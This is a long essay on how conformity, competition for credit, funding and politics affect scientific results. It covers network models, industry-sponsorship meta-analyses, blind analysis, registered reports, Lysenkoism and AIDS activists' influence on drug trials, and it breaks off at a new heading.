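Suppose a doctor knows that handwashing saves lives but will not start until two colleagues have. If all his colleagues feel the same way, nobody starts, even though they all believe Semmelweis. Their reluctance also harms undecided doctors, because a doctor who does not wash produces no evidence about washing.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten whose members chose between option A, which succeeded 50 per cent of the time, and option B, which succeeded 55 per cent of the time. When the members did not care about fitting in, the group settled on B in 96 per cent of simulations. When they gave fitting in some weight (k = 0.1), the group settled on B in only 55 per cent.

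The drop is less surprising than it looks, because at that value of k matching one neighbour is worth 0.1, twice the advantage of B over A. People like that care about little except fitting in, so their group chooses almost at random. With k at 0.5 and five options, groups found the best one only 19 per cent of the time, about the same as random choice. Groups that did not care about fitting in still found it more than 88 per cent of the time. More importantly, accuracy generally fell as k rose, at almost every setting Weatherall and O'Connor tried.

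Conformity did less harm when one option was much better than the other, since a large benefit can outweigh a wish to fit in. This may partly explain what happened in Vienna. Behavioral Scientist's *How Misinformation Can Spread Among Scientists* points out that the doctors were not at risk from childbed fever, and neither were their friends and relatives, because the clinic's patients were mostly poor. Weatherall and O'Connor contrast this with variolation, an early form of inoculation against smallpox that Lady Mary Wortley Montagu brought to England from Turkey. English doctors resisted it at first. But in 1722, with smallpox spreading through London, Princess Caroline had two of her daughters inoculated, and much of the nobility soon followed.

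The effect of conformity also depends on who is in touch with whom. With k at 0.1, groups arranged in a ring, where everybody has two neighbours, settled on the better option 87 per cent of the time. A person on the border between the two practices has one neighbour following each, so the pressures cancel out and they choose on the evidence. Adding one person in the middle who is in touch with everybody reduced the figure to 57 per cent. That person influences the others most and is also under the most pressure from them.

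In two tight cliques with a single link between them, one clique can settle on A and the other on B, and stay that way. The member of the A clique who is linked to the other sees good evidence for B and comes to believe it, but keeps choosing A to match the rest of the clique, so they never see results from B. When k was large enough, between 25 and 50 per cent of simulations with such cliques ended in this lasting division.

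Conformity can help when people cannot share their evidence directly. In 2010 Zollman modelled people who each receive one piece of private evidence and can share only their opinions. Adopting the majority view among their neighbours often made them more accurate, because it was the only way they could pool their evidence. The scientists in Weatherall and O'Connor's model can see one another's data, so they have much less to gain from conforming.

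Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that conformity is not the only possible explanation of how doctors treated Semmelweis. His theory conflicted with accepted theories of disease, and doctors may have thought it too improbable to believe despite his striking figures. They may also have taken him for a quack and distrusted his data. Doctors who found the theory implausible had a reason to doubt it, though a poor one as it turned out, whereas those who feared their colleagues' disapproval were responding to social pressure. Behavioral Scientist suggests that the remedies differ too, since contact with a different group should help doctors who are merely conforming but may make matters worse if they distrust that group.

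### When people share opinions instead of data

Pressure often affects what people say more than what they do. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, modelled people who receive private evidence about a yes-or-no question and then state an opinion in public. Each chooses the statement with the higher payoff:

payoff from a statement = α × probability that it is true + (1 − α) × share of neighbours who make it

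The probability is the speaker's own estimate, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the speaker cares about honesty. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that a claim is true and all her neighbours deny it. Affirming the claim is worth 0.8α to her and denying it is worth 0.2α + (1 − α), so she will say what she thinks only if α is above 0.625. If her neighbours are evenly divided, the wish to agree favours neither statement, and she will say what she thinks however little she cares about honesty.

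Listeners in this model know about the pressure but not about anyone's α. Like silence, agreement with all of one's neighbours is weak evidence, because a speaker under pressure might say the same thing whatever she believed. Listeners learn most from someone who contradicts a unanimous group, because only a person with strong evidence and a high regard for honesty would do so. But such people are rare, so speakers whose neighbours are evenly split are the most informative on average.

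In this model too, a ring gave the best results. The worst arrangement was a star, in which one person in the centre is everyone else's only neighbour. People at the edge never have neighbours who disagree with each other, so they are never free of pressure.

Mohseni and Williams proved that the community in their model always reaches the truth eventually, provided that evidence can be arbitrarily strong and that some people may care only about honesty. Weatherall and O'Connor's groups can stay wrong indefinitely, probably in part because their evidence depends on what people do. Doctors learn about handwashing only if somebody washes, whereas Mohseni and Williams's speakers keep receiving evidence whatever they say in public. When Weatherall and O'Connor let scientists occasionally ignore their neighbours and act on their own beliefs, groups that did so often enough became more likely to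 form accurate beliefs. This suggests that pressure on speech alone tends to delay the discovery of the truth, while pressure on what people are willing to try can prevent it.

### Competition for credit

Scientists also want to be first, which gives them a reason to do something different from their colleagues. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether such motives might serve science better than a pure love of truth. He imagined that the evidence favours the phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, they all switch theories when they hear the result. Each of them is rational, but anyone who wanted chemistry to succeed would rather have had some chemists working on each theory all along.

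Kitcher turned to a simpler case to do the mathematics. Chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build models, which everybody considers less promising. More workers improve a method's chances, but each extra worker adds less than the one before:

chance of success with n workers = p × (1 − e^(−rn))

Here p is the chance that the method would work with unlimited labour, and r measures how quickly extra workers help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models, and r is 0.2 for both. Kitcher assumed for simplicity that at most one of the methods would succeed, so the two chances can be added.

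| Chemists using X-rays / models | Chance that X-rays succeed | Chance that models succeed | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 15 / 5 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| 12 / 8 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The best number of chemists to assign to X-rays is (rN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2r, where N is the total number of chemists and p₁ and p₂ are the values of p for X-rays and models. That comes to 11.7, which rounds to 12. But if each chemist picks the method most likely to reveal the structure, all 20 choose X-rays.

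Chemists who want the credit will instead consider how likely they are to find the structure themselves. If all 20 use X-rays, each has a chance of 0.59/20, or about 0.03. Someone who leaves to build models alone has a chance of 0.054. Others will follow until nobody can gain by switching, which happens when 15 are using X-rays and 5 are building models. Their selfishness raises the community's chance of success from 0.59 to 0.76, close to the best possible figure.

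Chemists who cared about the community's success could do slightly better by agreeing to split 12 to 8. But somebody would have to persuade eight of them to work on the method they all consider worse, and competition works without an agreement.

Strevens (2003) developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* to explain why scientists give nearly all the prestige for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. He treats rewards in science as a way to distribute effort among projects for the greatest benefit to society, and argues that this rule does so especially well. Other people give this credit for being first to find the structure, whatever it turns out to be, whereas colleagues who expect conformity reward one particular choice. A desire for credit therefore need not bias scientists towards any conclusion.

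The argument makes the demanding assumption that each chemist knows how many others are using each method and how likely each method is to work. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models makes the models behave in qualitatively different ways. Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* concludes that the models are not robust enough to show that the priority rule produces the best division of labour.

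Kitcher also assumed that everybody can tell whether a proposed structure is right. But real findings often fail when other scientists repeat the experiment. Romero (2022), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, objects that the defence of the priority rule assumes findings will hold up. If they might not, a scientist can win credit by quickly publishing a mistake, while a colleague who checks the result gets little. A scientist who wants glory more than truth may also be tempted to fake a result. *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the risk to their careers would deter rationally greedy scientists from cheating, but this holds only if cheats are likely to be caught. Rivalry therefore seems most useful where answers are easy to check.

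### Sharing results more slowly

Competition keeps scientists working on several ideas by rewarding those who choose neglected ones. Zollman noticed that poor communication can have a similar effect. In the model of the two drugs, if all the doctors are in touch with one another, a few unlucky batches of results can lead the whole group to abandon the new drug, even though it is better. In a ring, only two neighbours hear about each batch, so doctors elsewhere keep prescribing the new drug and collecting evidence that may eventually correct the mistake.

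In his simulations, groups with fewer connections learned more slowly but were more likely to reach the truth. He called the benefit "transient diversity", because disagreement needs to last only long enough for the evidence to come in. In a 2010 paper, he showed that stubbornness can also preserve diversity, since people who start with extreme beliefs take longer to change their minds. Kitcher gives an example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, there seemed to be rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it, even if du Toit was unreasonable.

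Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage of poor communication often disappeared. In Zollman's version, the new drug succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. In groups of ten, with batches of 1,000 patients, the advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 51 per cent, and vanished at 52.5 per cent. It also shrank as groups and batches grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, a ring reached the truth every time and a fully connected group 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

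Sparse communication therefore helps only when a small group uses small batches of data to compare options that are almost equally good. Evidence is scarcest under these conditions, so it would be odd to respond by sharing less of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better ways to preserve diversity and avoid settling too early. Scientists could demand more data before accepting or rejecting a theory, or some could keep testing options that look unpromising, while everyone still shares their results.

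In all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, some temporary diversity was still needed. A little experimental evidence also suggests that communication can be too good. In a 2008 study by Winter Mason and colleagues, groups of people searched a space for the places with the highest scores, and the less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult.

### From models to real laboratories

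A model of this kind shows that an effect is possible under stated assumptions. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, for example, every doctor in a hospital could privately know that handwashing works and still never start washing. To show that this actually happened in Vienna, a historian would need letters or diaries in which doctors admitted that they believed Semmelweis and were afraid to say so.

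An effect found in a model deserves more trust if it survives changes in the model's assumptions. Weatherall and O'Connor claim this robustness for only one of their results, that conformity generally does harm. They say that other effects, such as lasting division between cliques, might occur in the real world. Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody has a good idea which real communities match which models.

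The models support different reforms to science, depending on the problem. If a field's main problem is bad luck with small samples, fewer connections between scientists may help. If the problem is conformity within cliques, their members need new contacts outside them. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled a third problem, in which some members of the community try to win the others over to a fixed view, as a company's scientists might. In their model, groups with more connections did better. A reformer who mistook a company's campaign for bad luck and reduced communication would therefore help the company.

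## Measured effects of money, careers and politics on results

Finding out how pressure has affected research requires data, not just models of what it could do. Researchers have therefore compared studies that differ in who paid for them, who carried them out or when a journal accepted them. Some of their findings show scientists breaking the rule that pressure never supports a hypothesis, but people can break a good rule, so these findings do not count against it. Other findings are more awkward for followers of Reichenbach, because they suggest that pressure can change what scientists conclude even when nobody treats it as evidence. If so, confining pressure to the choice of questions and hypotheses would not keep it out of the results.

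### When a star scientist dies

According to a saying based on a remark by Max Planck, science advances one funeral at a time. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this in the life sciences by examining the subfields of 452 eminent scientists who had died prematurely. Early deaths are useful here because their timing usually has little to do with how promising a subfield is.

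After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published fewer articles in the subfield. Other scientists published more, by 8.6 per cent on average in an earlier version of Azoulay and colleagues' paper. Many of them were new to the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. But outsiders entered only the subfields that were less hostile to ideas from elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues identify intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry, and conclude that stars tend to keep their dominant positions "a bit too long".

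The increase is modest, and citations measure how much attention a paper gets rather than whether it is true. The finding also doesn't show that the stars punished anyone. Outsiders may have stayed away because a brilliant competitor was likely to solve the best problems first. Still, the finding supports Okruhlik's argument that influences on which theories scientists pursue can affect what they conclude, however well they compare the available theories.

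### What sponsors choose to compare

Money can affect the design of a test as well as the choice of topic. The largest body of evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research. The 2017 update, still current in August 2026, covers 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with other studies of drugs and devices.

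| What the papers compared | Risk ratio, sponsored studies against others | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy that favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms that favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions that favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

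A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept track of them and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane concludes that there is an industry bias that the standard checks cannot explain. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several places where this bias could enter, including the framing of the question, the design, the analysis and the "spin" that authors put on their conclusions.

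A company can get a favourable result from a properly conducted trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. Suppose a new painkiller helps 60 per cent of patients, while an old one helps 65 per cent at the full dose and 45 per cent at half the dose. If the company compares its drug with the half dose, the new drug's success rate is 15 percentage points higher. The researchers can assign patients at random, blind everybody and report every result, and the trial will pass the standard checks. The finding is true, and it misleads only readers who take it to mean that the new drug is better than the old one at the dose doctors normally prescribe.

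A company can also favor its own drug through its choice of outcome. The maker of a fast but short-lived painkiller may measure pain after one hour instead of eight, and the maker of a heart drug may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks. A company can also test its drug against a placebo when patients need to know whether it is better than a cheaper drug they already take.

Companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs that they have good reason to think will work, which would explain part of the difference without any bias. This explanation is less convincing when rival companies test the same drugs against each other. In 2006 the psychiatrist Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90 per cent of those sponsored by a manufacturer favoured the sponsor's drug. Depending on the sponsor, olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat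 quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine.

A weak comparator is a problem for the separation view because the company can influence the result through the question and the design alone, even if everyone who handles the data afterwards reasons correctly. The review also found that sponsored authors were less likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results, but this is rule-breaking that no defender of the separation view would excuse.

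*Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (University of Sydney, 2017) reports that Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, responded by asking for checks that "take funding source into account". A sponsor's name, like the doctor's hunch about diabetes, is useful mainly to people who lack better information. For a drug trial, that information includes the doses, the outcomes and the number of other trials the company ran.

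### One set of data and 73 teams

Researchers with the same question and the same data still have to decide how to analyse the data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 research teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as pensions and health care. All the teams received the same international surveys, covering 31 countries, and submitted their plans before running their analyses. Every participant who finished would become a co-author whatever their team found, so nobody had a career reason to prefer one result.

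The teams produced 1,253 estimates. Slightly more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17 per cent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Fifty-four rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common features of the analyses and the teams, but these explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the estimates. They found no significant link between the results and researchers' expertise or attitudes.

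Some of the variation may reflect different hypotheses rather than disagreement. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the teams had two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, so they were testing several hypotheses. For example, immigration might weaken support for unemployment benefits but not for pensions. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They had not been looking for the best test of the hypothesis.

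*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), a later analysis, reported that the teams' politics had mattered after all. Before receiving their task, the participants had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social policies, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support. After adjustment for team size, skills, experience and disciplines, the gap was as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates. Five decisions together accounted for about two thirds of the gap, including whether to count all immigrants or only new arrivals, and which countries and years to include.

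Borjas and Breznau also explained why the original study had missed this effect. It had held researchers' methods constant when testing whether their views affected the results, which hides any influence the views have through the choice of methods. Similarly, comparing only days when the tracks were equally flooded would hide any train delays that rain causes by flooding them.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) soon disputed the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They reproduced the published numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of academic disciplines effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the claim about ideology. With those teams restored, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes them as finding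 no detectable effect in 81 of 84 versions of the analysis. It adds that the link appears only after adjusting for discipline. The unadjusted averages were close, at 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it.

Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that nothing in the criticism required them to correct their conclusions. They also observed that their critics had re-examined more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, which suggested the critics might be biased. This is an argument about the origin of the criticism. It could make a reader more careful, although people who re-examine studies probably choose ones they already suspect. It is irrelevant to whether the four teams dropped out of the analysis, which anyone with the data can check.

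The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *The new rule in economics* that the original article had marked results as significant at the 10 per cent level, rather than the more usual 5, and that the reply had moved to 20 per cent. But he also thinks it is wrong to treat an effect as zero just because it misses a threshold. Politics may still have had a small influence on the estimates, but only nine teams opposed immigration, too few to measure that influence well.

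Even a clear result would have been about the researchers' own values rather than outside pressure, since nobody was rewarding or threatening them. The original spread of estimates is the more secure finding. When competent researchers can get significant results in both directions from the same surveys, one who wants to please a funder may be able to do so with methods that each look reasonable. Criticism may provide some protection. Participants graded one another's methods without seeing the results, and Borjas and Breznau found that teams with strong views on either side got lower grades than moderate teams. However, the graders may just have preferred conventional methods.

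### Measurements that agree too well

Analysis can go wrong in a similar way in physics, where the pressure is often only a wish not to contradict respected colleagues. Four measurements of the speed of light published between 1935 and 1941 all fell between 299,768 and 299,776 kilometres per second. The physicists allowed for errors of around 10 kilometres per second, so the figures agreed more closely than anyone should have expected. All four were too low. The correct figure is about 299,792, which physicists reached with new methods after the Second World War.

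The American physicist Richard Feynman described how this can happen in a 1974 speech about Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan's figure was slightly too low because he had used an incorrect value for the viscosity of air. According to Feynman, later figures rose gradually instead of going straight to the correct one, because physicists who got a result much higher than Millikan's would look for a mistake and often find one, but would not look so hard when their result was close to his. Even if they were honest about every error they found, they would mostly find the errors that had moved their results away from the accepted figure.

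Clustering does not prove that this happened. Three of the four measurements of the speed of light used the same kind of electrical shutter, so a shared fault could have shifted their results in the same direction. The physicists may also have overestimated their random errors, which would make the close agreement less surprising.

Blind analysis prevents the problem whether or not it caused these particular mistakes. Physicists hide the answer from themselves until they have finished looking for errors:

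1. Someone outside the analysis changes the data by a secret amount, for example by adding a hidden number to every result.
2. The physicists check their equipment, correct errors and settle their methods, without knowing whether a correction moves the true answer towards the figure they expect.
3. They agree to make no more changes.
4. They learn the secret number, subtract it and publish whatever remains.

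Physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, without knowing their result until the analysis was done. Two people outside the team set the experiment's main clock to a slightly wrong rate and kept the rate secret. When the team learned the rate in 2021, their result agreed closely with an earlier measurement from another laboratory. The secrecy made that agreement stronger evidence, because nobody could have steered the analysis towards the earlier figure.

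A physicist who stops looking for errors on reaching a welcome answer breaks the rule that Popper and Reichenbach defended, even without noticing. The success of blind analysis suggests that scientists can sometimes enforce the rule rather than abandon it. Social scientists could use the same method. The organisers of the immigration study, for instance, could have secretly shuffled the immigration figures among countries and revealed the real ones only after every team had settled its methods. But blinding would not stop a drug company from choosing a weak comparator, because the company makes that choice before there are any data to hide.

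### Results that journals accept in advance

Researchers need publications to win jobs and grants, and journals have long preferred positive results, which support the hypothesis under test. Registered reports remove much of this pressure, since journals accept them before the results are known. In 2021 the psychologist Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

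O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, made a more careful comparison by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary articles. The registered reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses. In a sample of 12 articles of each kind, O'Mahony found signs of hypotheses invented after the results were known in some ordinary articles but in none of the registered reports. Articles with more positive findings also tended to be cited more, which gives researchers a reason to want positive findings.

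If 44 out of every 100 studies really do support their hypotheses, and unpublished results explain the whole gap between Scheel's figures, then fewer than 2 of the other 56 studies, or about one in 30, could be published for positive results to make up 96 per cent of published articles. Some of the gap must surely have other causes, such as flexible analysis. Another cause is that the two kinds of article test different hypotheses. Many registered reports repeat earlier experiments that the researchers doubt, and a researcher who expects a negative result has more to gain from a guarantee of publication.

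Preregistration without a promise of publication seems to make less difference. Among 193 pairs of psychology studies on related topics, the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results. One possible reason is that journals could still reject studies without positive results.

Drug regulators' records can be compared with journal articles about the same trials, which avoids the problem of different hypotheses. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues traced 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with the American Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, the companies left 22 unpublished, and 11 appeared in articles that made them look positive. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the agency judged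 only 51 per cent positive. The trials covered only one type of drug, but the comparison leaves little doubt that selective publication changed the evidence available to doctors.

Such selection may help explain why many published findings do not hold up. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that when researchers retested 274 positive claims from those fields, 55 per cent gave a significant result in the same direction. That figure does not measure the effect of pressure, because an honest result can also fail to replicate through bad luck or a change in conditions.

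Authors who describe a failed trial as a success break the rule against counting pressure as a reason. An editor who prefers positive results can do harm without breaking it. Even if every article the editor accepts argues soundly from its own data, readers will overestimate how often the treatment works. A weak comparator can also do harm without anyone breaking the rule.

### Judging an offensive conclusion

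Readers can be biased even when results are complete and accurate. In *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015) asked 101 people online to judge six invented reports of scientific studies. Three supported offensive claims, such as that men are more successful than women because they have greater motivation and mental ability. The others supported neutral claims, such as that people who eat breakfast are more likely to have a healthy weight. Participants rated the offensive studies as less plausible, less persuasive, less well conducted, less strongly supported by evidence and less worthy of funding. The differences were small, between 0.22 and 0.38 standard deviations.

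In a second experiment, with 141 students, only the plausibility ratings clearly differed between offensive and neutral studies, by 0.28 standard deviations. Half of the students were offered payment if their ratings matched those of experts. The offer raised their ratings of some aspects of the studies but did not reduce the difference between offensive and neutral ones.

Colombo and colleagues tried to choose offensive and neutral claims that were equally believable, so that only their moral content would differ, but they did not fully succeed. When an earlier group of students rated the credibility of the first experiment's claims from 1 to 5, the neutral claims averaged 2.4 and the offensive ones 1.65, mainly because the claim about breakfast was so easy to believe. Participants may therefore have marked down the offensive studies partly because they found the claims improbable.

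The experiments also tested lay people, as Colombo and colleagues acknowledge, so the results only weakly support their conclusion that the value-free ideal "is not attainable" in science. Experiments that Borjas and Breznau describe come closer to scientific practice. In one, psychologists reviewed versions of a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The versions differed only in whether the activists or other students had greater well-being, and left-leaning reviewers preferred the version that favoured the activists. In another, Norwegian researchers rated the design of an invented study more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

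These reviewers were breaking the rule, since the design was the same whatever the results. Colombo and colleagues suggest that their own participants may instead have demanded stronger evidence before accepting an offensive claim. Douglas would allow this if the participants were weighing the harm a mistake could do. But demanding stronger evidence would not explain why participants in the first experiment also rated the offensive studies as less well conducted.

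## Political and patient pressure on standards of proof

The reviewers in these experiments were researchers, or volunteers playing the part of researchers, but people outside a field sometimes also try to change how its members decide that a claim is proved. Soviet politicians did this in genetics, with disastrous results. American AIDS patients tried to change how drugs were tested, and some of the officials they had attacked came to agree with them. In May 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order to change the standards for the US government's own science, and it is too early to know the results.

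### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

In the late 1920s Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, was at a breeding station in Azerbaijan studying how cold affects crops. Harsh frosts often killed winter wheat in the fields, so Lysenko proposed chilling the seeds and sowing them in spring instead. He called this vernalization and claimed that it would greatly increase yields. He also believed that the treatment changed the plants' heredity, which geneticists already knew to be false.

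Researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had studied vernalization before Lysenko without seeing larger harvests, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019). In November 1929 four Soviet specialists nevertheless called it promising, but advised thorough tests before farms adopted it widely. Stalin was forcing peasants into collective farms, food was running short, and the government wanted quick results. In 1931 it ignored the specialists' advice and ordered farms to start using vernalization immediately, without the field trials.

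About six million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33. Geneticists were offering new crop varieties within four or five years, but Lysenko promised them in two or three. By 1935 his seed treatment, vernalization, had proved laborious and sometimes reduced the number of seeds that germinated. Lysenko, who rejected statistics, blamed enemies. Stalin found this explanation appealing, and a hunt for saboteurs followed, although the obvious conclusion was that the method did not work.

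The state then removed the critics. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, had collected seeds in about 50 countries, hoping to end hunger. He had also helped Lysenko in good faith when a minister asked him to. In 1935 Vavilov lost the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and Lysenko became its president in 1938. Between 1936 and 1938 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 full members on false charges. In 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the head of the government that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

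Even so, schools went on teaching genetics, and in 1947 biologists at Moscow State University openly attacked Lysenko's views. He appealed to Stalin, who promised the party's support and personally reviewed the speech Lysenko was to give at a special session of the academy. Lysenko had also promised Stalin a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800.

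The session opened on 31 July 1948 before about 700 people. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. One of them, the botanist Petr Zhukovskii, promised to accept Lysenko's method if it proved effective in practice. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined his report and approved it. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four did so later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused, and the party expelled him.

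The committee's approval had replaced biologists' judgement, and officials then removed the means of correcting it. They closed laboratories, withdrew textbooks and destroyed the mutant strains that geneticists needed for experiments. That autumn they dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted. Some breeders secretly kept using genetics. Pavel Luk'ianenko had bred a high-yielding, disease-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but told the session that his work followed Lysenko's school. Anyone who believed such claims would have credited Lysenko's methods with crops bred using genetics.

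In 1955, two years after Stalin's death, more than 300 scientists, including heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. Lysenko lost the academy's presidency but stayed on as an adviser to Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev. Genetics returned fully to Soviet teaching and research only after the party removed Khrushchev in 1964, and a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. Party officials had also planned a similar session to condemn relativity and quantum physics but, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, dropped it because the state needed nuclear research.

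### What AIDS activists wanted from drug trials

In March 1987 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. In the main trial, 19 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died within about six months, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT. People with HIV learned from this that drugs could help them and that some patients had to be in the placebo group.

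In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Epstein (1996) describes how AIDS activists organised. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators, many from the activist group ACT UP, surrounded the FDA's headquarters near Washington. They wanted access to drugs as soon as small early trials had shown them to be safe. They also wanted other designs to replace placebo trials, and the FDA to reject any trial that barred patients from taking medicines against AIDS-related infections. Trials, they said, should admit women, people of colour, drug users and people with haemophilia.

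Some of the activists' reasons were moral. People in one AZT trial could not take pentamidine, which helps prevent a pneumonia that killed many AIDS patients. Activists also held that they should judge the risks for themselves. Martin Delaney, who ran the San Francisco group Project Inform, had once joined a trial of a hepatitis drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. He thought this a fair deal, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials* (1997).

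Delaney's best argument, which he made to a meeting of infectious disease specialists in 1988, was that restricting access to drugs was ruining their trials. Patients who could get a drug only by enrolling would lie or pay bribes to get in. Once enrolled, they mixed their pills with other patients' to share the risk of a placebo, took other drugs in secret, and dropped out if they learned they were on the placebo. If a drug cuts the rate of illness from 20 to 10 per cent, researchers running a trial with 200 people in each group should expect about 40 cases against 20, a clearly significant difference. If half of the placebo group secretly take the drug, they should expect about 30 against 20, which is not significant, and they may abandon a drug that works. Delaney argued that people who could get treatment elsewhere would be more likely to follow the rules of a trial they chose to join.

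Ellen Cooper, who headed the FDA's antiviral division, answered that few people would enrol if they could get the drug elsewhere, so trials would slow or stop and later patients would suffer. This was a serious objection, but narrow entry rules were already keeping people out of trials. At one New York site, researchers testing the drug ddI screened 150 people with AIDS and found only three who qualified.

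### What researchers and regulators changed

Activists got researchers to listen partly by learning the science. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, listed every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for ACT UP's members. In 1989 Susan Ellenberg, a statistician on the government's AIDS trials, read the group's research agenda and disagreed with much of it but found some of it sensible. She invited activists to join her working group. Several statisticians there had long thought that doctors ran trials by needlessly narrow rules. *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, an earlier article by Epstein (1995), concludes that the activists changed how biomedical researchers establish knowledge. *The Epistemic Grounds for Lay Interference in the Conduct of Science* distinguishes professional from lay science on purely sociological grounds, which leaves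 open whether a layperson can be an expert, as Harrington could reasonably claim to be by 1989.

Patients and their doctors also ran trials themselves. In May 1987 activists asked Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, to recommend inhaled pentamidine for preventing pneumonia. He refused because there were no data on whether it worked. Groups in New York and San Francisco then tested it to gather the missing data, and the San Francisco group compared different doses so that nobody received a placebo. FDA officials inspected the New York group's methods and records, and in 1989 the agency approved the treatment, relying entirely on community trials for the first time.

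That summer Fauci also backed the "parallel track", an activist proposal to give promising drugs, while trials were still running, to people who could not join them. Activists pressed regulators to accept surrogate markers, laboratory measurements that stand in for illness or death. The main one was the number of T cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The FDA relied largely on T-cell counts when it approved ddI in 1991. In 1992 it adopted rules for "accelerated approval", under which a company may sell a drug for a serious illness based on its effect on a surrogate marker but must confirm the benefit afterwards.

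### The Concorde trial

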